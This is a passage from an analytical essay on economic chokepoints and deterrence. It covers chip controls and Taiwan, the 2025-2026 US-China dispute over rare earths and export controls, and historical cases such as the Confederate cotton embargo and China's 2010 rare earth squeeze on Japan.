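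In *The Economic Weapon* (Schaefer, Coates and colleagues, 2022), a forum on Mulder's book, the historian Liane Hewitt points out that German plans for a self-sufficient bloc in central Europe date from the First World War, before the League existed. Mulder answers that those plans were far removed from the practical decisions of the 1930s. Hewitt's point weakens the claim that the League's sanctions were responsible for Germany's pursuit of self-sufficiency. An older fear of blockade could still have contributed, since Britain and its allies had blockaded Germany during that war.

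Mark Harrison's 2023 review of *The Economic Weapon* summarises the book as finding that Germany, Italy and Japan already wanted to overturn the international order, and that fear of sanctions shaped their strategies and helped decide when and where they struck first. This narrower claim fits Japan better than the claim that sanctions created the desire for war.

Mulder does not think that cutting off supplies always backfires. In the summer of 1940 the United States and Britain restricted Spain's oil for a few weeks and then relented. Holding back two tankers in Houston was enough to show General Franco what Spain would lose by joining Germany, and Spain stayed out of the war. Spain was exhausted after its civil war, and Hitler had no oil to spare for it. Japan was stronger and had oil fields within reach. Spain also got its supplies back just by staying neutral, so it could expect them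 to continue. Japan would have had to give up territory it had spent years fighting for.

### American AI as a target

Mulder compares the 1941 oil embargo on Japan with the chip controls on China, which again involve the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, this time with Japan on their side. He does not go as far as saying that the two situations are the same. Chip controls do far less damage than the embargo, which threatened to halt Japan's ships and much of its industry. China also makes some AI chips of its own.

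A Chinese attack to obtain chips would resemble Japan's attack to obtain oil. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that China could have a different motive, since it could gain by depriving the United States of Taiwan's chips even if it captured nothing.

Proponents of this view consider the American lead in AI narrow and largely the result of better chips. Because export controls already deny China many of those chips, they argue, China would lose less than the United States if production in Taiwan stopped. American developers would have trouble expanding their compute, and Chinese developers could catch up using domestic chips.

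This opportunity would not last. TSMC began making chips for Nvidia in Arizona in 2025, but still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. Once the United States is independent, China will gain much less by destroying or isolating the Taiwanese factories. Building factories in America therefore eventually removes the motive, but until then it gives Beijing a reason to act early. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that Xi has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027.

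This argument depends on what Chinese leaders believe about AI. If they expect it to be a useful technology like many others, slowing American progress by a few years would not be worth a war. They would have a serious motive if they thought the United States was about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, and would gain a lasting military advantage from it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it is unclear whether Xi believes this. China has concentrated on applying AI in areas such as robotics, which may mean its leaders think talk of AGI is exaggerated. The two analysts also expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing's decision about Taiwan.

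*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) argues that strong states may try to hold back the growth of weaker ones, and that a weaker state may choose war even while it is rising. By this reasoning, China might fight even if it were gaining on the United States in most respects, if it thought Washington could keep it permanently behind in AI.

Sherry Hsiao's *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, gives reasons to doubt that AI has changed Beijing's thinking much. It argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, which wanted the island long before large language models existed. Nvidia's Rubin platform alone relies on 150 supply chain partners in Taiwan. The paper also reports that Chinese regulators are considering whether to bar companies such as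 Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. Beijing would have little reason to impose such a ban if it were planning to seize TSMC's factories for its AI industry.

Hsiao adds that Chinese developers have narrowed the gap since May 2026, citing the Kimi K3 model that Moonshot AI released in July. This makes the scenario in Powers-Riggs and Bresnick less likely for now, because leaders who see their own companies catching up have less reason to fear falling behind permanently.

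### Capture and denial

The usual reply to the comparison with Japan is Pham and Scholten's point that an army can seize and use an oil field but cannot seize a chip supply network. This addresses attacks meant to capture the factories, but not attacks meant to deprive the United States of chips, which only need to stop production. Production is easy to stop because the factories rely on foreign suppliers, which is also why they would be useless to an occupier.

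To cover this, the earlier inequality for Taiwan needs another term, N, for the value Beijing places on slowing American AI. U is still the value it places on unification, and V the value it places on captured factories. Suppose again that Beijing expects to lose 90 by attacking.

| What Beijing believes | U | V | N | Total gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could run the factories, and AI is not decisive | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | It attacks |
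| It could not run them, and AI is not decisive | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | It holds back |
| It could not run them, and AI is decisive | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 | It attacks |

Persuading Beijing that the factories would be useless moves it from the first row to the second, but doesn't change the third. The proposals to wreck TSMC's machines or switch them off from abroad have the same limitation. They would reduce V to zero, but if China invaded to stop the supply of chips, carrying out the threat would achieve China's aim.

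Denial also has weaknesses. Chips that American companies have already installed would keep working. Suppose the United States starts with five times China's compute, as Camba estimated for training, and that American compute doubles every year while China's grows by half. After two years the United States would have almost nine times as much. If losing Taiwan stopped American growth completely at the start of those two years and left China's unaffected, the United States would still have more than twice as much at the end.

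An attack would therefore achieve little if the decisive advance in AI were only months away, or if it were fifteen years away and the United States had time to build factories elsewhere. For an attack to make sense, Beijing would have to believe that the advance will come between those times and that a Chinese lead or a tie would be worth a war. Beijing might instead blockade Taiwan, which could stop chip exports without an invasion, and it could lift the blockade in return for concessions.

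American dependence on Taiwan could also help deter an attack. If Hsiao is right that Taiwan now matters more to Washington, the United States is more likely to fight for it, and Beijing should expect to lose more by attacking. This is Addison's original argument for the silicon shield, applied to AI instead of computers. Hsiao wants Washington to use its dependence to make a business case for stability, both at home and with Beijing. That could strengthen American resolve, but it would also remind Beijing how much it could damage American AI by stopping Taiwan's factories.

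## Did the threat work? Rare earths and chips, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the United States and China used their chokepoints against each other in a dispute over tariffs and export controls rather than territory. They imposed, dropped and traded enough measures to allow a rough check on whether fear of being cut off held either country back.

### From the April licences to the October controls

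On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on goods from nearly every country. Two days later China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply, and several car production lines in the United States and Europe shut down, according to S&P Global's *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns* (2026).

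Both governments raised their tariffs above 100 percent that month and cut them again in May after talks in Geneva. Washington soon complained that Beijing was still holding back rare earths. It ordered Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA to stop supplying China with chip design software, according to China Briefing's running timeline, *US-China relations in the Trump 2.0 era* (2025). After further talks in London in June, Beijing approved more rare earth export licences, and in July Washington lifted the software orders. Export volumes recovered in June and July, but S&P Global reports that European car-parts makers complained of unpredictable approvals for the rest of the year.

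Supplies of yttrium, which is used to coat jet engine turbines, did not recover. China shipped 333 tons to the United States in the eight months before April 2025 and 17 tons afterwards, according to *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026), a brief from the Washington research institute FDD. In June 2026 aerospace manufacturers were still rationing yttrium.

In late July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the administration had told BIS to avoid tough moves against China, to protect the trade talks and Trump's chances of meeting Xi. The newspaper cited current and former officials, but Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal*. Nvidia had just announced that it would resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the resumption as "part of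 US negotiations on rare earths and magnets".

On 29 September BIS nevertheless issued a major new control, the affiliates rule. American exporters need a licence to supply foreign organisations on the US Entity List, but a listed company could avoid this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule extended the licence requirement to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. China's commerce ministry condemned the rule and promised to respond.

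Beijing responded on 9 October by adding five more rare earths to its control list, bringing the total to 12 of the 17, and announcing the 0.1 percent rule for foreign-made products. It said it would generally refuse licences for military users and would review applications for advanced chipmaking case by case. It also announced controls on lithium batteries and graphite. Most of these measures were to take effect on 8 November or 1 December.

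The next day, Trump threatened to add a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November and to restrict exports of "any and all critical software". He also said there was no longer any reason to meet Xi. Within ten days he called the tariff "not sustainable".

### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a truce. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year, halved a 20 percent tariff linked to the drug fentanyl and abandoned the 100 percent tariff. Beijing suspended its October controls for a year and agreed to buy more American farm goods. It also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons.

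The two governments described the deal differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. China had agreed to suspend only the October measures, and Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* called the status of the April controls ambiguous.

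In practice, the April licensing continued. In December 2025 Beijing gave three Chinese magnet makers general licences meant to simplify exports, but these companies mainly supply carmakers. In a survey that month by the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, 40 percent of respondents said their applications were taking longer than the 45 days that Chinese rules allow. The law firm Fredrikson found the licensing system still in place after the Beijing summit of May 2026. It was still in force in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

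China also kept its ban on selling dual-use goods to the American military. The United States kept its limits on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, though it loosened them for some older chips. Each side therefore still controlled the supplies that mattered most to the other's armed forces.

### The truce under strain in 2026

- In February Reuters reported that Washington had shelved several technology curbs before Trump's planned visit to China, including limits on Chinese hardware in American data centres, according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026). The Pentagon also published a list of Chinese military companies that named Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, then withdrew it shortly afterwards without explanation.
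- On 20 February the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers.
- In April the Commerce Department ordered several American toolmakers to stop shipping certain equipment to Hua Hong, a Chinese chipmaker.
- On 14 and 15 May Trump met Xi in Beijing. The White House said China would address American shortages of yttrium and other minerals, but the Chinese commerce ministry's summary did not mention rare earths. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China's record on critical minerals "satisfactory, but not excellent".
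- In June the Pentagon added 188 entities to its list, including the three companies it had named in February. On 22 June China banned dual-use exports to ten American companies. They included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which had received $550 million and $1.6 billion in federal investment to build a rare earth supply outside China.
- In late July Washington banned imports of new foreign-made models of advanced robots and power inverters, and added 43 Chinese companies to a forced-labour blacklist. China responded on 5 August with five measures, including a ban on exporting drones and drone parts to the United States. It called them "restrained".
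- From 20 to 23 September negotiators met in New York and Washington to prepare for a meeting of the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). Bessent then announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027.
- On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls to that date, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. It also extended its suspension of an export ban on 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Washington did the same for the affiliates rule.
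- On 16 November BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in foreign data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day.
- On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They were friendly, but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) adds that the talks brought no tariff changes.
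- On 24 November the South China Morning Post reported that China had extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

### What held Washington back and what did not

Deterrence here means that Washington dropped a step it wanted to take because it feared Chinese retaliation, and compellence means that Chinese pressure led it to undo a step it had already taken.

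| Date | What Washington did | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Reportedly told BIS to avoid tough new controls | Deterrence, in part |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Compellence, in part |
| September 2025 | Issued the affiliates rule | Neither |
| November 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule | Compellence |
| February 2026 | Shelved technology curbs and withdrew the Pentagon list | Possibly deterrence |
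| April 2026 | Stopped some tool shipments to Hua Hong | Neither |
| June 2026 | Published the Pentagon list | Neither |
| July 2026 | Banned imports of new robots and inverters | Neither |
| November 2026 | Kept the affiliates rule suspended | Probably deterrence |
| November 2026 | Restricted access to AI chips abroad | Neither |

China's clearest success was the suspension of the affiliates rule. Washington issued the rule, Beijing responded with its October controls, and a month later the two governments suspended both. *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* (Lowenkron, 2025) reports that the White House described the suspensions as a direct exchange. The Wire China goes further and says the Chinese restrictions forced Washington to delay its rule.

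The same episode shows deterrence failing. By September 2025 officials in Washington knew that China could stop car factories by withholding magnets, because it had done so that spring. BIS issued the affiliates rule anyway. Officials may not have expected China to retaliate over a rule about subsidiaries, or may have thought the rule was worth the risk. Like de Gaulle in the Aosta Valley, they gave way only after the other side had acted.

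The truce then turned the dispute into something closer to deterrence. The affiliates rule and China's October controls are both finished regulations that have been temporarily suspended. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the affiliates rule only "until January 10, 2027", and China's suspension ends on about the same day. Washington could have let its rule take effect in November 2026 by doing nothing, but it renewed the suspension, presumably because it expected the Chinese controls to return otherwise. This fits Schelling's description of a state that sets up its threat and then waits.

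Some observers think Beijing gained much more. In *America Has Lost Its Leverage Over China* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, Henrietta Levin argues that the Busan deal gave China "an effective veto" over some American national security measures. She says Washington also agreed not to impose new export controls aimed specifically at Chinese entities.

Washington's later actions do not fit this argument well. Its orders on Hua Hong, issued about three weeks before the essay appeared, targeted a single Chinese company. The November rule covered every large Chinese user of foreign data centres without naming companies, and Washington issued it three days before a summit. China could make some controls more harmful to the United States, but it could not prevent them. Levin's claim that the two governments had come to negotiate over the reach of the Entity List is better supported.

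Tariffs are weak evidence that deterrence worked. In May 2026 China's commerce ministry said it hoped American tariffs would not exceed the level agreed in Busan. Washington imposed a 12.5 percent tariff in July to replace part of what the Supreme Court had struck down, and in August Bloomberg reported plans for another 7.5 percent. Together these would total 20 percent, the same as before. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had already said in February that Washington did not intend to go above the old level, so Beijing probably did not prevent a higher tariff.

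### Other reasons for American restraint

Sources told the Financial Times that the pause in 2025 was meant to protect trade talks and a possible summit. Trump had made a similar concession in 2018, when he lifted the ban on American sales to ZTE after Xi asked him to during trade negotiations. China had not yet used rare earths against the United States at that point, so Trump might have held back in 2025 even if American factories had needed nothing from China.

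It is hard to tell whether Washington held back because it wanted a deal or because it feared shortages, since rare earths were one of the main things it wanted from a deal. The timing of later measures does not settle the question. If Washington held back because of summits, it should have been careful before each of them. It was careful in February 2026, but it sent the Hua Hong orders three weeks before the Beijing summit and issued the chip rule just before the Shenzhen summit. Fear of shortages does not explain those decisions any better, because American manufacturers still depended on Chinese supplies.

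Lobbying is a good explanation for the chip sales, which Nvidia had sought, but it does not obviously explain why Washington shelved limits on Chinese hardware. The November rule gives this explanation some support. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight. Both suggest that doing nothing had become politically harder at home. In terms of the inequality, Washington's gain from acting rose, while the loss it expected from Chinese retaliation need not have changed.

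In 2025 China also retaliated by raising its own tariffs and not buying American soybeans for months, and Washington wanted relief from both. The historian Chris Miller thinks the rare earth shortages mattered more. In *EMERGENCY POD* (Schneider and Ottinger 2025), an interview recorded just after China announced its October controls, he says the costs of tariffs barely showed up in national economic data, but threats to car production brought an immediate political reaction. The Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs cannot explain Washington's restraint in February 2026, because reports of the shelved curbs had appeared eight days earlier.

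Finally, some officials wanted to sell China more chips, which helps to explain the H20 and H200 decisions. But the administration as a whole is unlikely to have changed its mind about export controls, because it also issued the affiliates rule, the Hua Hong orders and the November rule.

Fear of rare earth shortages best explains why the affiliates rule was suspended, because the exchange was explicit and the Chinese controls came first. The upcoming summit explains the shelving of the curbs in February 2026 at least as well as that fear does. The H20 decision probably had several causes.

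### What better evidence would look like

Lutnick's remark is the most direct account from an official, but it does not settle the matter. In the same month, he also defended chip sales as a way to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. An official who has made an unpopular concession has a reason to present it as part of a bargain, though Lutnick could have believed both explanations.

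Internal records would be more useful. Drafts of the shelved rules might show who stopped them and when. If officials discussed estimates of how long American magnet stocks would last before they made a decision, that would suggest they feared a cut-off. Instructions that mentioned only the summit would suggest they wanted a deal.

Such records would be more informative than another case of restraint before a summit, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an observer considers the two explanations equally likely.

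| Evidence | Its probability if fear of shortages was the reason | Its probability if the wish for a deal was the reason | Chance that fear was the reason, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington shelves a rule before a summit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50 percent |
| A memo shows that officials dropped a rule after a briefing on magnet stocks | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83 percent |

The first piece of evidence does not change the odds, because it is equally likely under both explanations. The second is five times as likely if fear was the reason, so it moves the odds to five to one in favor of fear.

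Future American decisions will also help show whether the threat worked. If the United States gets enough rare earths from other suppliers and then tightens its controls while still seeking a trade deal, fear of shortages was probably an important restraint. If it remains cautious even with enough supply, something else was probably restraining it. This test may take years. China's listing of MP Materials and USA Rare Earth could delay it further by discouraging other companies from supplying them, although FDD notes that neither had reported immediate disruption.

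### Whether American threats restrained China

The software orders of May 2025 seem to have worked as compellence. Beijing approved more rare earth licences in the following weeks, and Washington lifted the orders. But the two governments were also negotiating over tariffs, and Washington allowed H20 sales again soon afterwards, so China got something in return. China also kept the licensing system and continued to sell the United States very little yttrium.

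Trump's threats in October 2025 had similarly mixed results. After he threatened a 100 percent tariff and restrictions on software, China suspended its new controls before most had taken effect. In return, the United States suspended the affiliates rule and halved a tariff. Miller thought China had intended the controls from the start as a move ahead of negotiations. If so, China gave up controls it had created to trade away, and the American threats may have mattered little.

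Chris McGuire, a former White House official who took part in the same interview, thought Washington could have pushed harder. McGuire argued that it had escalation dominance, meaning it could do more damage than China at each further step. For example, it could require a licence for every chip of 14 nanometres or below going to China, and for phones and computers containing them. McGuire thought the threat alone would probably have persuaded both sides to drop their controls.

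Miller agreed that the United States was stronger in semiconductors but doubted that a threat affecting so many consumer goods would be credible. China could also respond outside the chip industry by hurting American manufacturers, and Miller thought its government could tolerate more economic pain. Washington never made McGuire's threat, so nobody knows how Beijing would have reacted. Trump's remark that his own tariff was unsustainable supports Miller's doubts about American resolve.

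McGuire also warned Washington against answering China with controls it wanted anyway for security reasons, since it would have to give them up when China withdrew its own. Something similar happened to the affiliates rule three weeks later, although Washington had issued that rule before the Chinese controls.

American power did not deter China from requiring licences in April 2025, announcing wider controls in October, or retaliating in June and August 2026. But Beijing has been careful since the truce. It has not put the October controls into effect, and its retaliation has been narrower than those controls. After the chip rule of November 2026, the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry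 called the rule "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. Yet within about a week, China had extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban.

China has its own reasons for such caution. Another broad cut-off would drive more customers to other suppliers. Xi and Trump were also due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). But Beijing also knows that if it brought back the October controls, the affiliates rule would probably return, so each government seems to be deterring the other from at least one measure.

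Fear of sudden tariffs may also have restrained Beijing. The Supreme Court's ruling left Trump with tariff laws that are slower to use, and China retaliated in June and August, after the ruling. But Washington had also resumed its measures against Chinese companies by then, so Beijing may have been bolder because of the ruling or may simply have had more to retaliate against.

Both governments have suspended some of their broadest measures while continuing to blacklist companies and ban individual products. This pattern resembles what nuclear strategists call the stability-instability paradox, in which rivals who deter each other from the worst attacks feel freer to fight on a smaller scale.

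### Trade measures and war

In most of these cases, the government that held back gave up little. Washington could suspend the affiliates rule for a year and bring it back later, and Beijing could do the same with its October controls. In the inequality, the gain from acting was small, so even a modest threat could outweigh it. A Chinese government that believed it was losing its last chance to take Taiwan would see a much larger gain from acting. Success in delaying a regulation is therefore very weak evidence that the same chokepoint could prevent an invasion.

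The confrontation is also better evidence of Chinese leverage over the United States than of the reverse. It might bear on whether fear of losing rare earths would keep Washington from helping Taiwan. Levin worries that the new relationship could encourage Beijing to test American resolve over Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi said that Washington "should keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But there is no public evidence that rare earths caused Trump's delay in selling arms to Taiwan.

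## How beliefs about control and self-sufficiency go wrong

In 2025 and 2026, Washington and Beijing acted on guesses about how long each could do without the other's supplies. Governments have often been badly wrong about this, as the Confederacy was when it stopped selling cotton to Britain in 1861 and Russia was before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China's restrictions on rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 and the 2025 dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia involved less obvious mistakes.

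### Why dependence is hard to measure

Private companies hold most of a country's stocks, in warehouses, on ships and in half-finished products, and they rarely publish the amounts. Substitutes are even harder to count, because many don't exist until a shortage makes them worth producing. For example, a survey of the world's cotton fields in 1860 would have missed the cotton that Egyptian farmers planted a few years later, after prices had soared.

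A company may not know where its supplies come from. Suppose a carmaker buys a part from five firms in five countries, a fifth from each, and believes it is well protected. If four of those firms send their parts to the same city for finishing, whoever controls the city can stop 80 percent of the carmaker's supply. The carmaker can't see this in its records, which list only the firms it pays.

People who know about a dependence often have reasons to misstate it. A country that controls a technology wants its rival to think a cut-off would be devastating, while the rival wants that country to think it would achieve nothing. This is one reason to be careful with China's claims about its own chips. Companies that want their government's help may exaggerate how much a cut-off would hurt them, and foreign governments may believe them.

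The political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) writes in *War and Misperception* that only war can determine the true military balance. Similarly, only a cut-off would show whether the holder or the buyer was right about how much control the holder has. But a cut-off also makes buyers look for other suppliers, so the holder loses some of its control by testing it.

### Mistakes that better data would not prevent

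Leaders can misread even good figures. In an earlier article, *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis argues that deterrence can fail when the two sides disagree about how much a punishment would hurt or how likely it is. He thinks misjudging the likelihood is probably the more important cause of failure.

Jervis describes several habits of mind that lead to such errors, including overconfidence. In experiments, people gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer, but only about 75 percent of the ranges did. An official who is 90 percent sure that a rival's stockpiles would last between three and nine months should probably allow for a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

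People also tend to believe that the policy they prefer is better in every respect. Supporters of a ban on nuclear tests thought that testing was dangerous to health, had little military value and hindered further treaties. Opponents disagreed on all three points, although the points are largely unrelated. Similarly, someone who favours an embargo may come to believe that it will hurt the rival badly, cost little at home and leave the rival no substitutes.

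New evidence often fails to correct these beliefs, because people interpret it to fit what they already think. If a rival opens a new chip factory, analysts will see it as progress or as wasted subsidies, depending on whether they already expected the rival to become self-sufficient.

Some errors last because they are useful. In the 1930s the British overestimated by a factor of 25 the damage each ton of German bombs would do. They had extrapolated from a few raids on London in the First World War, and nobody produced a competing study. Jervis points out that the estimate suited almost everyone. The Royal Air Force owed its independence to the belief that bombing could decide wars. Supporters of appeasement could argue that war would cost too much, and their opponents could argue that Britain needed more aircraft. Jervis calls the result self-deterrence, because British fears went far beyond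 anything Germany had done to create them.

The British were also wrong about supplies, but in the other direction. They exaggerated the vulnerability of the German economy, partly because they thought it was already fully stretched when the war began. They were evidently not cautious in judging the threat they posed to Germany, even though they were pessimistic about another threat.

The experimental evidence for these habits is solid, but Jervis considers the evidence from historical cases much weaker. Most of his examples are about military force, so cotton is a better test of whether leaders make the same mistakes about trade.

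### The Confederacy's cotton embargo

In the late 1850s the United States supplied 77 percent of the 800 million pounds of cotton that Britain used each year (Beckert 2004, *Emancipation and Empire*). Enslaved people in the South grew nearly all of this American cotton. In 1858 Senator James Henry Hammond of South Carolina told the Senate that if the South supplied no cotton for three years, "England would topple headlong and carry the whole civilized world with her." In the same speech, which Teaching American History reprints as *Cotton is King*, he said that the South could go three years without planting cotton and might emerge stronger. He was therefore claiming both control over others and self-sufficiency at home.

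The Confederacy acted on this belief soon after the Civil War began. It wanted Britain to recognise it as an independent country, and stopped exporting cotton when Britain did not. Exports ceased in July 1861, before the Union's naval blockade was effective (Powell, 2021, *British cotton and the American Civil War*). Southerners expected quick results. According to American Heritage, Edmund Rhett of South Carolina told the London Times that Britain would have to recognise the Confederacy by the end of October.

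Rhett's timetable did not allow for British cotton stocks, and sources disagree about why these lasted as long as they did. Mississippi History Now's *Cotton and the Civil War* puts them at a million bales, about six months' supply at roughly 400 pounds a bale. It attributes them to a surplus, built up through large harvests and fear of war, that delayed the worst of the shortage until late 1862. Powell denies that there was a surplus. He argues that the cotton trade held only the stock it normally needed, which lasted because mills worked shorter hours and merchants who expected a brief war sold what they had.

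Other countries increased their exports, but slowly. Beckert gives these figures, in millions of pounds:

| Exporter | 1860 | 1862 | 1864 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 346 | 395 | 550 |
| Egypt | 50.1 | 82 | 174 |
| Brazil | 27.4 | 30.8 | 47.6 |
| Total | 423.5 | 507.8 | 771.6 |

Britain had been using about 616 million pounds of American cotton a year. The three countries' extra exports could have replaced at most 14 percent of that in 1862 and 57 percent in 1864, and some of their cotton went elsewhere. The rise in India's share of British supply, from 16 percent in 1860 to 75 percent in 1862, makes the replacement look more successful than it was. India's total exports had grown by only 14 percent, and its share rose mainly because the American cotton was gone.

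The South was largely right about how hard its cotton would be to replace. Powell estimates that from 1862 to 1864 British mills produced only 36 percent of the yarn the market needed. By early 1863 more than 500,000 people in Lancashire, a quarter of the population, were receiving public assistance, but Britain still did not recognise the Confederacy.

Confederate leaders misjudged what the suffering would lead to. In a companion interview, *How British cotton affected America's Civil War*, Powell says they assumed that Britain depended on cotton as completely as they did. British manufacturers encouraged this belief. Henry Ashworth, a major mill owner, said that the failure of a cotton crop would "utterly destroy" the country's manufacturing prosperity. But only about a sixth of the population relied on cotton for its income, and most of the rest did well in the 1860s. Many Britons also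 hated slavery, and the government had to consider Canada and the grain Britain bought from the North.

Powell suggests that the South might never have seceded if its leaders had not taken British recognition for granted. This is hard to prove because they had other reasons to secede, above all to protect slavery. But if Powell is right, their exaggerated belief in a chokepoint helped start a war in which about 700,000 people died.

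The embargo also set off a search for substitutes, which nobody could have measured beforehand. Indian cotton was dirty and had short fibres and seeds that were hard to remove. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, examined British patents for machines that prepare and spin cotton. Before the war, 4 to 6 percent of them concerned the machines most important for Indian cotton. During the war the share rose above 15 percent. The manufacturer Dobson & Barlow went through four cotton gin designs in four years. Between 1862 and 1868 the waste from using Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30 percent.

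These improvements came too late to prevent the shortage, and they did not permanently displace American cotton. By the late 1870s India's share of British cotton imports had returned to its prewar level, and by 1880 the South was exporting more cotton than in 1860.

### China's squeeze on Japan in 2010

In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near the disputed Senkaku Islands. About two weeks later, Japanese companies began having trouble getting rare earths out of China. Beijing never announced a ban, so some doubt that there was one, and *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan* questions the usual account. But a Japanese government survey, cited in ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, found that all 31 companies in the trade that responded had met obstacles. The stoppage lasted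 nearly two months, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*.

Japan released the captain on 24 September, only days after the stoppage began, so its factories can hardly have run short by then. Fear of a shortage may have influenced the decision, but so may a general wish to end the dispute. The stoppage also continued for weeks after the release, so freeing the captain was not its only purpose.

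Human Progress reports that the price of cerium, a rare earth used to polish glass, rose from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to a peak of $150.55. China's dispute with Japan was only part of the cause, because China had also cut its export quotas for the rest of the world by 40 percent. Investors who expected high prices to last were mistaken. Molycorp, an American company, reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, but prices collapsed and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2015.

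Seaman (2012) describes glassmakers replacing cerium oxide with other materials, including zirconium. This was poor evidence that China's control was weak, because cerium is one of the most abundant rare earths, and replacing it in polishing powder is much easier than replacing dysprosium in a magnet that has to work when hot.

Japan's later figures are misleading in a similar way. *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*, by Davis and Notoya, says the country's long effort to find other suppliers is now "a model for countries" trying to do the same. How much the effort achieved depends on the measure.

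| Rare earths that Japan imports | China's share earlier | China's share later |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | About 90 percent | About 60 percent |
| Metals only, without compounds | About 50 percent in 2018 | 63 percent in 2024 |
| Heavy rare earths | Not given | 100 percent |

The 60 percent figure comes from Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026), which warns that some kinds of rare earths still have no good alternative. The figures for metals and heavy rare earths come from TrendForce, which cites Japan's economy ministry for the latter. Japan had greatly reduced its overall dependence on China but still relied on it for the materials that were hardest to replace.

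Trade statistics can also hide where a material came from. *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports* reports that in one January Vietnam sent Japan about 221 tons and Malaysia just over one ton. Yet Lynas, the Australian company that Japan has backed since the crisis, has a processing plant in Malaysia. Some of Lynas's output may reach Japan through other countries, and so may some of China's.

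After China restricted exports to Japan again in January 2026, Japan sought to replace the lost supply. Caixin Global's *After China Curbs, Japan Secures 75% of Lynas Heavy Rare Earths* (2026) describes a new agreement between Lynas and a joint venture of the Japanese state and the trading house Sojitz. The venture will receive most of Lynas's heavy rare earths, as well as 5,000 tons of neodymium and praseodymium a year at a minimum price of $110 a kilogram. The minimum should help Lynas survive a price collapse like the one that ruined Molycorp.

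The mistaken belief in this case was that a falling total meant growing self-sufficiency. China's restraint may have made this belief easier to hold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Rare Earths Chokehold* (2026) notes that Beijing threatened to restrict rare earths during the trade war of 2019 and 2020 but did not do so then. Anyone who concluded from this that the threat was empty had been proved wrong by April 2025. Beijing may also be overlooking weaknesses of its own, since China gets some of its rare earth ore from Myanmar, a dependence that Sanderson (2026), in a paper for RUSI, treats as a risk.

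### Russia's reserves and gas

After Western governments sanctioned Russia for seizing Crimea in 2014, Russia prepared for harsher sanctions. By February 2022 its central bank held about $640 billion in foreign currency and gold, enough to pay for well over a year of imports. Because the threat seemed to come mainly from the United States, the bank had cut the dollar's share of its reserves from more than 40 percent at the start of 2018 to about 11 percent four years later. It bought gold and yuan, but kept about a third of its reserves in euros and smaller amounts in pounds and yen.

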